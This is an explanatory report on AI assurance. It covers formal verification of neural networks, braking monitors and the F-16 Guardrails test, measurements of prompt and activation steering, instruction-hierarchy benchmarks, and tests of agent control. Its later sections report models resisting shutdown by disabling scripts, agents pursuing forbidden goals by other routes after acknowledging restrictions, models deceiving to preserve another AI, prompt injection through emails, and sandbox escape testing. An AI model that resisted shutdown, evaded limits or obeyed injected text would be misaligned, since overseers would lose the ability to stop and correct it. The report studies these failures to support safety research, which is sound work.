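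Difficulty depends on more than size. The VGG16 network is nearly 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but the tools did better on it, partly because some of its checks let only a single pixel vary. Transformers, the type of network behind today's text generators, contain more complicated functions than the ReLU. The team that proposed this test and built the winning tool made its transformers unusually shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify.

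The image checks are also much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. Each one shows only that a network gives the same label to one photograph and its near copies. For the quadrotor, the tools checked whole regions of possible positions and speeds, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One image classifier in the competition labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, while ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of such images right. For 66% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel's brightness. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labelled only 57% of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 35% would stay correct under changes of that size.

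Verifiers are programs and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a counterexample. An unfinished tool accounted for most of the errors, and the winner made only one. Another tool, which made ten errors elsewhere, reported 200 proofs out of 200 for the vision transformers. A false proof could easily go unnoticed in this test because its designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs it rounds numbers, so an output very close to a limit may fall on either side of it. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

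### A monitor that can brake

With runtime assurance, engineers don't need to verify the network. A simple, checked component monitors a complex one and takes over when it is about to leave its safe limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that F-16 fighter jets have carried for years. It monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path, and if it predicts a crash, whatever the cause, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

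A similar monitor could supervise a neural network that drives a car. Suppose the car is travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle, the brakes take *t* seconds to respond, and they then slow the car by *b* metres per second every second. The monitor must act while the obstacle is still at least this far away:

*D* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes respond, and the second is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 m/s², *D* is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. If the monitor always brakes fully at that distance, the car cannot hit the obstacle, whatever the network commands.

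A wet road might halve the braking to 2.5 m/s². The stopping distance then doubles to 80 metres, so the monitor must act 90 metres from the obstacle. If it still waits until 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The dry-road calculation is correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the wet road allows, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Engineers could design for the wet road from the start, but on a dry road the monitor would then interrupt the network 40 metres earlier than necessary. They could also have the car slow down in the rain to 14.6 m/s, a speed at which 50 metres is enough even with the weaker braking. Neither solution helps if the sensors first detect the obstacle at 30 metres, or if a child steps into the road at that distance. Engineers can therefore prove only a more modest claim, such as that the car never hits a stationary obstacle that was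 visible from far enough away.

### Control barrier functions

The monitor intervenes all at once. A control barrier function lets the supervisor intervene gradually, and applies to machines with more complicated motion. The usual model of the machine is

*ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

where *x* is its state, such as its position and speed, and *ẋ* is the rate at which the state changes. The input *u* is what the controller can choose, such as how hard to brake. The function *f* gives the change that would occur with no input, and *g* describes the effect of the input. Engineers then choose a function *h* that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The supervisor allows only inputs that satisfy

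∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*))

The symbol ∇*h* is the gradient of *h*, which measures how *h* changes with each part of the state. The whole left side is the rate at which *h* changes over time. The increasing function *α*, with *α*(0) = 0, sets how quickly the machine may approach the limit. The value of *h* can fall quickly when the machine is far from the limit, but it cannot fall at the limit, where the right side is zero. If some permitted input satisfies the inequality in every safe state, a supervisor that enforces it keeps the machine safe.

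For the car, a suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), where *d* is the distance to the obstacle and the delay is left out to keep the formula short. *h* is the distance that would be left if the car braked fully now. If *u* is the actual braking, *h* changes at the rate −*v* + *vu*/*b*. With *α*(*h*) = *h*, the inequality becomes *u* ≥ *b*(1 − *h*/*v*). At 20 m/s on a dry road, it requires no braking at 60 metres, 2.5 m/s² at 50 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres. On the wet road, it may require 5 m/s² when the brakes can deliver only 2.5, so no permitted input satisfies it.

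The distance *d* alone would not work as a barrier function here, because a car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s still counts as safe but cannot stop in time. Finding a function that accounts for the limited force the machine can apply is often the hardest part.

### A test on a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues found a way around this difficulty and tested it on an F-16 modified for experiments. Their system, Guardrails, has a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. It continually simulates what would happen if the aircraft began this turn now. A state counts as safe if the simulated turn breaks no limit on the way and ends in a condition that the aircraft can maintain. The system then blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup manoeuvre:

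command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup

The weight *λ* is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from its limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region. The pilot therefore loses authority gradually and regains it by flying away from the limit. The proof needs only mild technical assumptions about the pilot's commands, so in principle it would also apply to commands from an AI.

In September 2024, a human pilot flew the aircraft with instructions to try to break the limits. The system completed all 14 planned tests. It kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, although the pilot tried to push through both. In another test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards a forbidden area, but the aircraft kept flying parallel to the area's boundary.

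The system did not fully enforce a 4 g limit on the force the pilot feels. It never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The proof used a simplified model in which the aircraft's response never overshoots a command, so capping the command was enough. The real aircraft responds in a more complicated way, and the model also treated it as a single point and ignored wind. As with the wet road, the proof was correct for the model but did not quite fit the real machine.

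Fourteen successes would not be much evidence by themselves, since a system that failed one time in ten would have a 23% chance of passing all fourteen tests. They are more persuasive alongside a proof that explains why the system should work. Whoever set the altitude limits could enforce them against the pilot, but the pilot could switch Guardrails off, and did so to end one of the tests.

### Why text is harder

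Engineers need only a distance, a speed and a simple rule for the braking monitor. A general-purpose text generator has no equivalents. No agreed formula separates harmful text from harmless text, and the harm often depends on the reader. The lethal dose of a medicine, for example, is useful to both a nurse and a poisoner. The braking formula serves as a world model, a mathematical description of what will happen to the car. To prove that an answer will do no harm, someone would need a world model of how the answer would affect people and events.

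The range of inputs is also a problem. An ACAS Xu check covers infinitely many encounters, but each is described by five numbers with known minimum and maximum values, and texts have no such bounds. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every text up to a given length. It can do better only if the inputs have a structure it can describe compactly, and the set of everything a user might type has no such structure.

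Some researchers therefore verify smaller claims about language. One test in Ladner and colleagues' competition used two networks of about 4,000 parameters that classify sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A larger model turned each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated paraphrases and drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and the tools tried to prove that the network gave every point in the box the same label. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, finding counterexamples in 662. A proof would not cover a paraphrase whose numbers fell outside the box.

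*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a text generator from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The method tests whether the model still chooses the same next word fragment when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. At one size of change, it certified 40% of 50 samples. The certificates are not strict proofs, because they depend on a safety margin that the researchers enlarged until they found no more errors. Each certificate also covers only one word fragment, not a whole conversation.

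Other methods set limits on probabilities. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that accounts for every output whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. This suits short answers better than essays, because any particular long text is extremely improbable. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) formally bounds the probability of a harmful output, but relies on a trained classifier or a human moderator to decide what is harmful, so the bound is only as good as that judgement. Filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs have a similar weakness. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) verifies only the last stage of such filters, and gives no certificate for kinds of harm missing from the examples used to build the specification, such as encouragement of self-harm.

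Runtime assurance carries over more easily to agents, since a program can check their actions against exact rules. For example, it can check the rule "make no payment before a manager approves it" whatever text the agent produces along the way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes monitors that check each rule within milliseconds, but it lists translating ordinary language into formal rules as an unsolved problem. An instruction such as "don't embarrass the company" is harder to translate than a payment rule.

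### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes extending this kind of assurance to very capable AI. Such a system would have a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would produce a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit. Society already demands high safety standards for critical infrastructure, and the paper argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to provide comparable evidence.

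Critics mostly doubt the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a solver could use, and nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says some proposals for biological safety would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks people who built only such tools would lose out to those who built generally capable AI.

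The objection is strong against guarantees about everything an AI might cause, but weaker against guarantees about a car's brakes or an aircraft's altitude, where simple models have worked well. The proposal also allows for uncertainty in the world model. But a bound on the probability of harm is meaningful only if the model includes the ways harm could occur, and an unknown biological mechanism would not appear in it.

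A second objection, that proofs take too much skilled labour, has become much weaker since 2025. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the leading models of late 2025 as having crossed a threshold in formal proof. Nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof, because a small checking program rejects any invalid step. But this program cannot detect a wrong specification, so it would accept a valid proof about a car even if the specification assumed that the brakes always work as they do on a dry road.

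The same progress changed Safeguarded AI, the main programme that grew out of these ideas. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme, which originally set out to show that powerful AI could work behind a "gatekeeper" that would let it act only with mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved so fast that the programme no longer needed to develop specialised AI to use its tools. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million has moved from that work to the tools themselves. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and will end in 2027.

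This aim is more modest than the original one. If an AI writes a program and a checker confirms that it meets its specification, people can use the program without knowing anything about the AI's intentions. This gives them control over that program, but the proof doesn't cover the AI's other actions. Hatfield-Dodds had already welcomed this use of verification, so the research programme has moved closer to its critics' position.

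Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine. One of the programme's goals is software that checks during use whether observations still fit the mathematical model. A car could do this by comparing its deceleration with the figure in the proof and slowing down if its brakes are weaker than the proof assumed. It is much less clear what measurement would reveal an error in a model of how people respond to a text.

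## Laboratory measurements of how well prompts steer text and image generators

Researchers can test a text generator by sending it thousands of requests and measuring how closely the outputs match them. The results are probabilities, and nobody can prove that the generator will respond well to every request. But the tests don't require a description of what happens inside the generator, so they also work on models far too large for today's verifiers.

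Researchers have applied control engineering to prompts for several years. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) proposed a control theory of prompting. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Apple, argues that theoretical work on generative models has often relied on impractical assumptions. Its method assumes little more than that the measured quantity has a minimum and a maximum.

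### Dialogue as a control process

Cheng and colleagues treat a conversation as a system that someone is trying to control. It begins in a state *x*₀, such as an opening line. At each turn, the user gives an input *u* (a prompt), and the generator produces a new state *x* (a text or an image). A program *h* measures this state and returns a value *y* = *h*(*x*), such as the length of a sentence or a formality score between 0 and 1.

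The reachable set of a starting point *x*₀ contains every value that some series of permitted prompts can produce from it. The controllable set contains the values reachable from all starting points or, in a looser version, from at least a share 1 − *α* of them. Suppose the starting points are four possible openings, and prompts can produce sentences of length 2, 3, 5 and 8, each length from exactly three of the openings. With *α* = 0.25, the controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}, but with *α* = 0 it is empty, because no length is reachable from all four.

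Neither set depends on which prompt produces which value. A generator that produced sentences of length 8 when asked for 3, and of length 3 when asked for 8, would have the same reachable set as one that produced the requested lengths. Cheng and colleagues capture this difference with calibration, which they measure by the average gap between the requested and actual values and by how strongly the two correlate.

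### How many dialogues are enough

Finding the exact reachable set would mean trying every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues sample. They divide the range of values into *N* bins and disregard any bin that a randomly chosen prompt hits with a probability below *p*. Any other bin escapes *m* independent samples with a probability of at most (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most *N*(1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. To keep this chance below an error *δ*<sub>R</sub>, the researcher needs at least *N* samples and also

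*m* ≥ ln(*δ*<sub>R</sub>/*N*) / ln(1 − *p*)

With 10 bins, *p* = 0.05 and *δ*<sub>R</sub> = 0.0005, the right side is 193.1, so each starting point needs 194 dialogues.

The researcher then repeats the procedure from *k* starting points and keeps only the bins that turned up every time. A bin that too few starting points can reach will probably drop out along the way. The number of starting points must satisfy

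*k* ≥ ln(*ε* *δ*<sub>C</sub>) / ln(1 − *α*)

where *ε* limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and *δ*<sub>C</sub> is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. With *α* = 0.1 and both of these at 0.05, the right side is 56.9, so 57 starting points are enough. That makes 57 × 194 = 11,058 dialogues, with an overall confidence of 0.95 × 0.9995<sup>57</sup>, or about 0.92.

The first bound requires only moderately more samples than necessary. In a check on one text generator, it required 104 when about 40 would have been enough. Accounting for rare outputs takes many more samples. Lowering *p* from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number of dialogues per starting point from 194 to 9,899. At the usual setting, a harmful answer counts as unreachable if only one prompt in a hundred produces it. The prompts also come from a fixed template, so the results do not show what an attacker could obtain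 with a cleverer template.

The second step can exclude values that belong in the controllable set. When *α* = 0.1, a value that 95% of starting points can reach belongs in the set, but if the other 5% never produce it, it has only about a 5% chance of remaining after all 57 rounds. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate omits nothing that belongs in the set, but this is true only of values that every starting point can reach. A finding that a model is fully controllable is therefore more reliable than a finding that it is not.

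### Formality, word length and odd numbers

Cheng and colleagues tested three small text generators, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have three or four billion parameters. In the main task, the prompt asked for a story at a given level of formality, such as 25%, and another program scored the story's formality. If the score did not match the request, an automatic reply stated the requested and actual figures and asked for another attempt. Each dialogue had up to five turns and began with an unrelated opener.

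Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable after five turns, and all tended to be too formal. The researchers then added five sample sentences, ranging from "hey man how's it goin" at 0% to a very formal invitation to the terrace at 100%. With these examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, one turn with examples gave wider control than five turns of feedback without them, while SmolLM3-3B benefited more from feedback.

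Feedback did not bring the models steadily closer to the target, even though it included the exact score. They often overshot and sometimes got stuck. When asked for 96.31% formality, Qwen3-4B produced "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. Told that this was too formal, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and finally back to "at once".

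The ranking of the models changed from task to task. These are the shares of the range that were controllable with five examples and five turns:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Part | All | All |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
| An odd or an even number | Not all | All | Not all |

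Qwen3-4B did worst on word length, where it often wrote stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an odd or even number as requested, but its success depended on the conversation opener, so it was not controllable in the strict sense. A high average score can hide starting points from which the same prompts do not work.

The results show that someone who has tested control over one simple property of a model's output cannot assume similar control over another. They do not show how controllable text generators are in general, because these are easy tasks for small models and, as Cheng and colleagues stress, each guarantee holds only for the chosen prompts, starting points and measuring program.

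### Reaching an output and getting what was asked for

The image tests show the difference between reachability and calibration most clearly. Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for between 0 and 20 objects of one kind on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. For the best model, FLUX-s, the average error was 3.52 objects for a typical kind. The requested and actual numbers had a correlation above 0.9, so asking for more objects produced more, but rarely the exact number requested. An automatic detector counted the objects, and its miscounts may account for some of the error. Every trial began from the same empty starting point, so this task did not test control from different ones.

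Position was harder to control. When the prompt asked for an object in a corner or in the centre, the models tended to put it in the centre. FLUX-s could place objects in all five positions but often put the object in the wrong one.

Saturation, the vividness of an image's colours, gave the strangest result. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced images across the whole range from grey to vivid, so they were fully controllable by the formal definition. But the correlation between the requested and the actual saturation was below 0.1, so asking for a particular saturation had little effect on the result. Cheng and colleagues call saturation "not controllable" in their main text and describe the two models as "theoretically controllable" in an appendix. The descriptions are consistent if control has more than one meaning. If it means bringing a system to a chosen behaviour, it requires calibration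 as well as reach, because the controller needs to know which prompt to use.

### What people manage to get

A person can adapt a prompt more freely than a template can, which might make up for poor calibration. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested this with real users. They divide a user's disappointment into two parts:

best imaginable − obtained = (best imaginable − best producible) + (best producible − obtained)

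The first bracket is the shortfall that occurs because the model cannot produce what the user wants. The second is the steerability gap, the shortfall that remains even when the model could have produced it.

To isolate the second gap, Vafa and colleagues asked people to recreate pictures with the same image generator that had made them, so every target was known to be producible. The 277 participants tried to match 554 pictures from ten models, with five attempts each. Other people judged 60% of the results unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with 10%.

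Practice helped people only a little, as their fifth attempt was closer to the target than their first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers also had a text generator reword each person's first prompt without access to the target or any of the images. With the same number of attempts, this rewording produced 52% of the improvement that people achieved, so much of their progress may have been luck.

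In 54% of first attempts, judges thought the prompt described the target image better than it described the image the model made from it, so the problem was not only how users described pictures. A smaller test, in which people tried to get text generators to reproduce a rewritten headline, had similar results, and judges were very satisfied only 17% of the time.

Users got better results by choosing among variations of an image than by rewriting their prompts. After an initial prompt, the system showed them variations of the current image, and they picked the one closest to what they wanted. Once the researchers had trained the system to suggest useful variations, the last image was better than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for rewritten prompts, and the average improvement was more than twice as large. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022,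 because they needed access to its internal workings. The models in the main study are also old, so its percentages may not apply to current ones.

Vafa and colleagues warn against judging a model by steerability alone, because a generator that could make only one picture would be perfectly steerable. When they restricted the random numbers a model could start from, people came closer to their targets, but the model could make fewer of the pictures someone might want.

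### Side effects

A request to change one property of a text may also change others. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured these side effects in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* by scoring each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.6 without changing the formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.5 for both. The steering error is the distance between the result and the goal, √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22. Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction as a share of the requested change, 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33. The side effect is the unrequested change as a share of the whole movement, 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.71.

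That last figure is close to the best result in the main test, which used 2,048 rewriting requests. Llama3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, had a median side effect of 0.718. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. When asked only to make a text harder to read, the model usually made the text more formal too. Requests that went against this pattern, such as making a text harder to read but less formal, had a median error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that followed it.

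More careful prompts, including ones that told the model to change nothing else, did not solve the problem, but taking the best of several attempts helped. The best of four attempts by a model with 8 billion parameters had a lower median error than a single attempt by any model in the study. Good rewrites were therefore possible but uncommon. This method needs a way to score every attempt, and doubling the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

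Chang and colleagues also retrained the smaller model by rewarding low steering error, in a simpler test with only difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, better than the best of 128 attempts from the original model, which averaged 0.210. Average side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The original model's figure was artificially low because the model had returned the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, and unchanged text has no side effects.

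### Steering from the inside

Prompts are not the only way to steer a generator. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, list four places to intervene: the prompt, the model's weights or structure, its internal activations, and the step that selects each word fragment of the output. Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. Activation steering changes them directly, usually by adding a fixed vector:

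*a*′ = *a* + *sz*

Here *a* is the original activations, *z* is a direction associated with the desired behaviour, and *s* sets how far the activations are moved in that direction. A simple way to find *z* is to average the activations over texts that show the behaviour and subtract the average over texts that do not. Only someone with access to the model's internals can do this, such as the provider of a hosted model or anyone who runs an open-weight one.

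Prompting usually steers a model better than changing its internal activations does, though the latter seems more direct. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two small Gemma models bring given concepts into their answers while staying fluent and relevant. Prompting worked best, followed by retraining. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into more interpretable features, did poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this last result. With a better procedure for choosing and labelling the features, sparse autoencoders performed almost as well as a standard form of retraining.

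*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on three open-weight models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. One test used five simple rules, such as writing in lowercase or avoiding commas. Stating the rule in the prompt achieved 90% to 96% compliance, while the best internal method for each model achieved 28% to 39%. No internal method ever got a model to end its answer with the exact words "Hope this helps!"

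Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Steer Like the LLM*. They measured how an instruction in the prompt alters a model's activations and found a strong effect at some word fragments and almost none at others. A fixed vector pushes equally hard everywhere, so it is poorly suited to producing one particular closing sentence. When they trained a steering method to vary its strength as prompts do, it compared well with prompting on two of their three benchmarks.

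Internal steering compares better with prompting when the target is a general disposition. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that internal steering scored an average of 90.8 for inducing personality traits in Llama 3.1 8B, against 87.9 for prompting. For imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge, internal steering scored 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly found that steering worsened as the requested behaviour became more specific. In Cai and colleagues' tests of tool use over several turns, the best internal method slightly outperformed prompting on all three models, but the highest success rate was only 10.5%.

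### Whose instructions prevail

Each test described so far had only one controller. In commercial products, the deployer usually writes a system prompt with standing rules, and the user then makes requests that may conflict with them. If a model always obeyed the latest message, users could override the deployer's rules. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks any text the model reads through tools, such as an email or a web page.

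McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations in 2,323 such conflicts. In one type, the system prompt forbids a word and the user asks the model to say it. In another, the user asks for a summary of some emails, one of which contains an instruction to do something else. These are the percentages of conflicts in which the higher-ranking instruction prevailed:

| Model | System prompt against user | User against text from a tool |
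|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.8 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

A model can protect the deployer's rules well but the user's task much less well, as Grok 4.20 does. When a model follows text from a tool instead, control passes to whoever wrote that email or web page, even though they have no authority over the system.

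Compliance also varied by rule. Models kept to a permitted topic in 97% of conflicts, but obeyed a ban on all tool use in only 53%. They were better at resisting harmful actions than at protecting the content of their answers. They refused to close other customers' support tickets 94% of the time, but resisted instructions to misreport information only 45% of the time. Average compliance rose from 78% to 93% when the deployer's system prompt included clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it.

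AI judges can distort measurements of this kind. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that they often prefer an answer that obeys the user over one that obeys the system prompt, and that most did worse than random guessing on examples from one set of conflicts. McCauley and colleagues used fixed rules for most of their scoring, and their AI judge agreed with human verdicts on all 300 answers they compared.

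A model that follows the wrong instruction may still represent the conflict internally. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user when the user and the system prompt conflicted, but that its activations predicted which one it would follow. Steering those activations raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The experiment covered only four conflicts about matters such as format and style, so it is not evidence that the method would work for safety rules.

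### Whether more capable models are easier to steer

Greater capability has improved some kinds of control much more than others. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on the formality task, using prompts without examples. The share of the formality range that prompts could control kept growing up to the largest size. Calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and levelled off between 4 and 8 billion. Even the largest model had an average error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for picking formality levels at random. The 4-billion model had done far better with five examples and feedback, so improving the prompt helped more than using a larger model on this task.

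Chang and colleagues similarly found that median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version, while side effects shrank only slightly and the total steering error hardly changed. The pattern was the same for GPT models up to GPT-4.1 and for the DeepSeek and Qwen families. In Vafa and colleagues' study, larger image generators were only marginally easier to steer than smaller ones from the same family.

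Models have improved most clearly at obeying the instruction hierarchy. Between GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.4, compliance rose by about eight percentage points in both types of conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides* also found that the system prompt had a stronger effect in larger models of the Gemma 4 family. But size alone cannot explain the differences, since Gemma 4 31B far outperformed Qwen 3 235B, which has more than seven times as many parameters. Training models to obey the hierarchy probably matters more.

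All these measurements predate the leading models of late 2026. The gap is widest for side effects, where the newest models tested date from early 2025. Later models may well cause fewer side effects, but better obedience to a system prompt would not be enough to show this, because a model can obey the right person and still change things nobody asked it to change.

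## Tests of whether AI agents stop and stay within limits

Researchers measure how well prompts steer single texts and images. Controlling an agent requires more than prompt steering, because an agent may act before anyone has read its output.

Suppose an agent is clearing out a company's old files and, halfway through, the manager orders it to leave the legal folder alone. The agent must keep following the order for hundreds of steps, even if it later works from a summary of the conversation instead of the full record. It must obey in its use of tools as well as in its text, because it could reply "Understood" and then delete the folder. The order must also arrive before the folder is deleted, unless somebody kept a backup.

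Small failure rates add up over a long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of keeping to a restriction at each step, independently of the other steps, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a breach. Real failures are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a compliance rate that would be excellent for a chatbot may be poor for an agent.

Li and colleagues list five properties that a controllable agent needs: persistence, timely interruption, a clear ranking of whose orders prevail, limits that hold during use and do not rely on training alone, and records that people can inspect afterwards.

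### ControlBench

Li and colleagues built ControlBench to test agents for such control. It has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six risk categories, which include tampering with trusted software, evading rules and monitoring, and gathering information about internal systems. Each task combines an objective with a safety or control condition, a behaviour the agent should not complete, and a criterion for failure. The agents used GPT-5.2 and ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects a model to tools.

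These are the shares of tasks the agents failed, with and without two kinds of added safeguard. SafeSkills are public add-ons meant to discourage unsafe behaviour, and AutoSkills is an open-source framework that selects such add-ons automatically.

| Tasks | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six categories | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
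| Keeping unauthorised access to a system | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Agents that failed the tests often acknowledged the restriction and added words of caution, but then kept pursuing the forbidden goal by another route.

Li and colleagues count an agent as failing if it continues to plan after a stop signal or gives usable help with a harmful request, so the overall rate of 0.63 is not the share of stop orders that the agents ignored. They generated many of the tasks with techniques for coaxing models into harmful behaviour, and the score therefore mixes willingness to do harm with failure to yield to authority. An agent that refused all 900 tasks would score a perfect 0, even if nobody could interrupt it during legitimate work.

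The safeguards were also weak examples of their kind. Both influence what the agent chooses to do, rather than having the computer enforce permissions regardless of the agent's choices. Li and colleagues present them as samples of current practice and do not claim to have tested a full system of runtime control. Their results are good evidence that such add-ons help only slightly, but they provide little evidence about an agent that has no access to the internal systems.

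### Orders to shut down

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has published more direct tests of stopping since 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes their design. A model works through a series of questions, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, it learns that its next request will run a script that shuts it down. The researchers count the model as resisting if it still answers later questions, which it can do only because it has access to the script.

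*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) reports that some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction not to. The statistical uncertainty of about one percentage point covers only repeated runs of the same set-up, not other situations. Models differed greatly, and their behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. They were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, which is surprising because developers train models to give the system prompt priority.

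This test gives the model two instructions, to finish the questions and to allow the shutdown, and the model may resist shutdown because it is unclear which instruction takes priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated this explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team concluded from the model's reasoning that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

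Palisade Research had also tried stronger wording, up to a statement that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the resistance, but apparently not all of it. The effect of clearer wording also depends on the model and the exact words used.

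The ambiguity explanation makes a survival instinct less likely, but it is only partly reassuring about control. An agent that disables its off switch to finish some sums is as hard to stop as one that does so to survive, although an operator who foresees the conflict may be able to correct the first agent by adding a sentence to its instructions.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* treats most of the results for twelve of the models as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to catastrophe. Palisade's experiments support the first claim, but the second needs more evidence, because a model that ignores an unexplained order during a quiz might well comply when the order and the reasons for it are clear.

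Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would result in another AI model being shut down. All seven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted to preserve the other model. The methods the researchers saw included deception and disabling the shutdown. The behaviour is evidently not limited to one developer's models, but the experiment does not show how often each model would do this in ordinary use.

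### Sandbox tests of newer models

Most of the models in these shutdown experiments date from 2025. More recent evidence comes from a related test, in which the model receives no order to stop but should stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately weakens sandboxes and gives its Claude models routine tasks that something outside the sandbox would help them finish.

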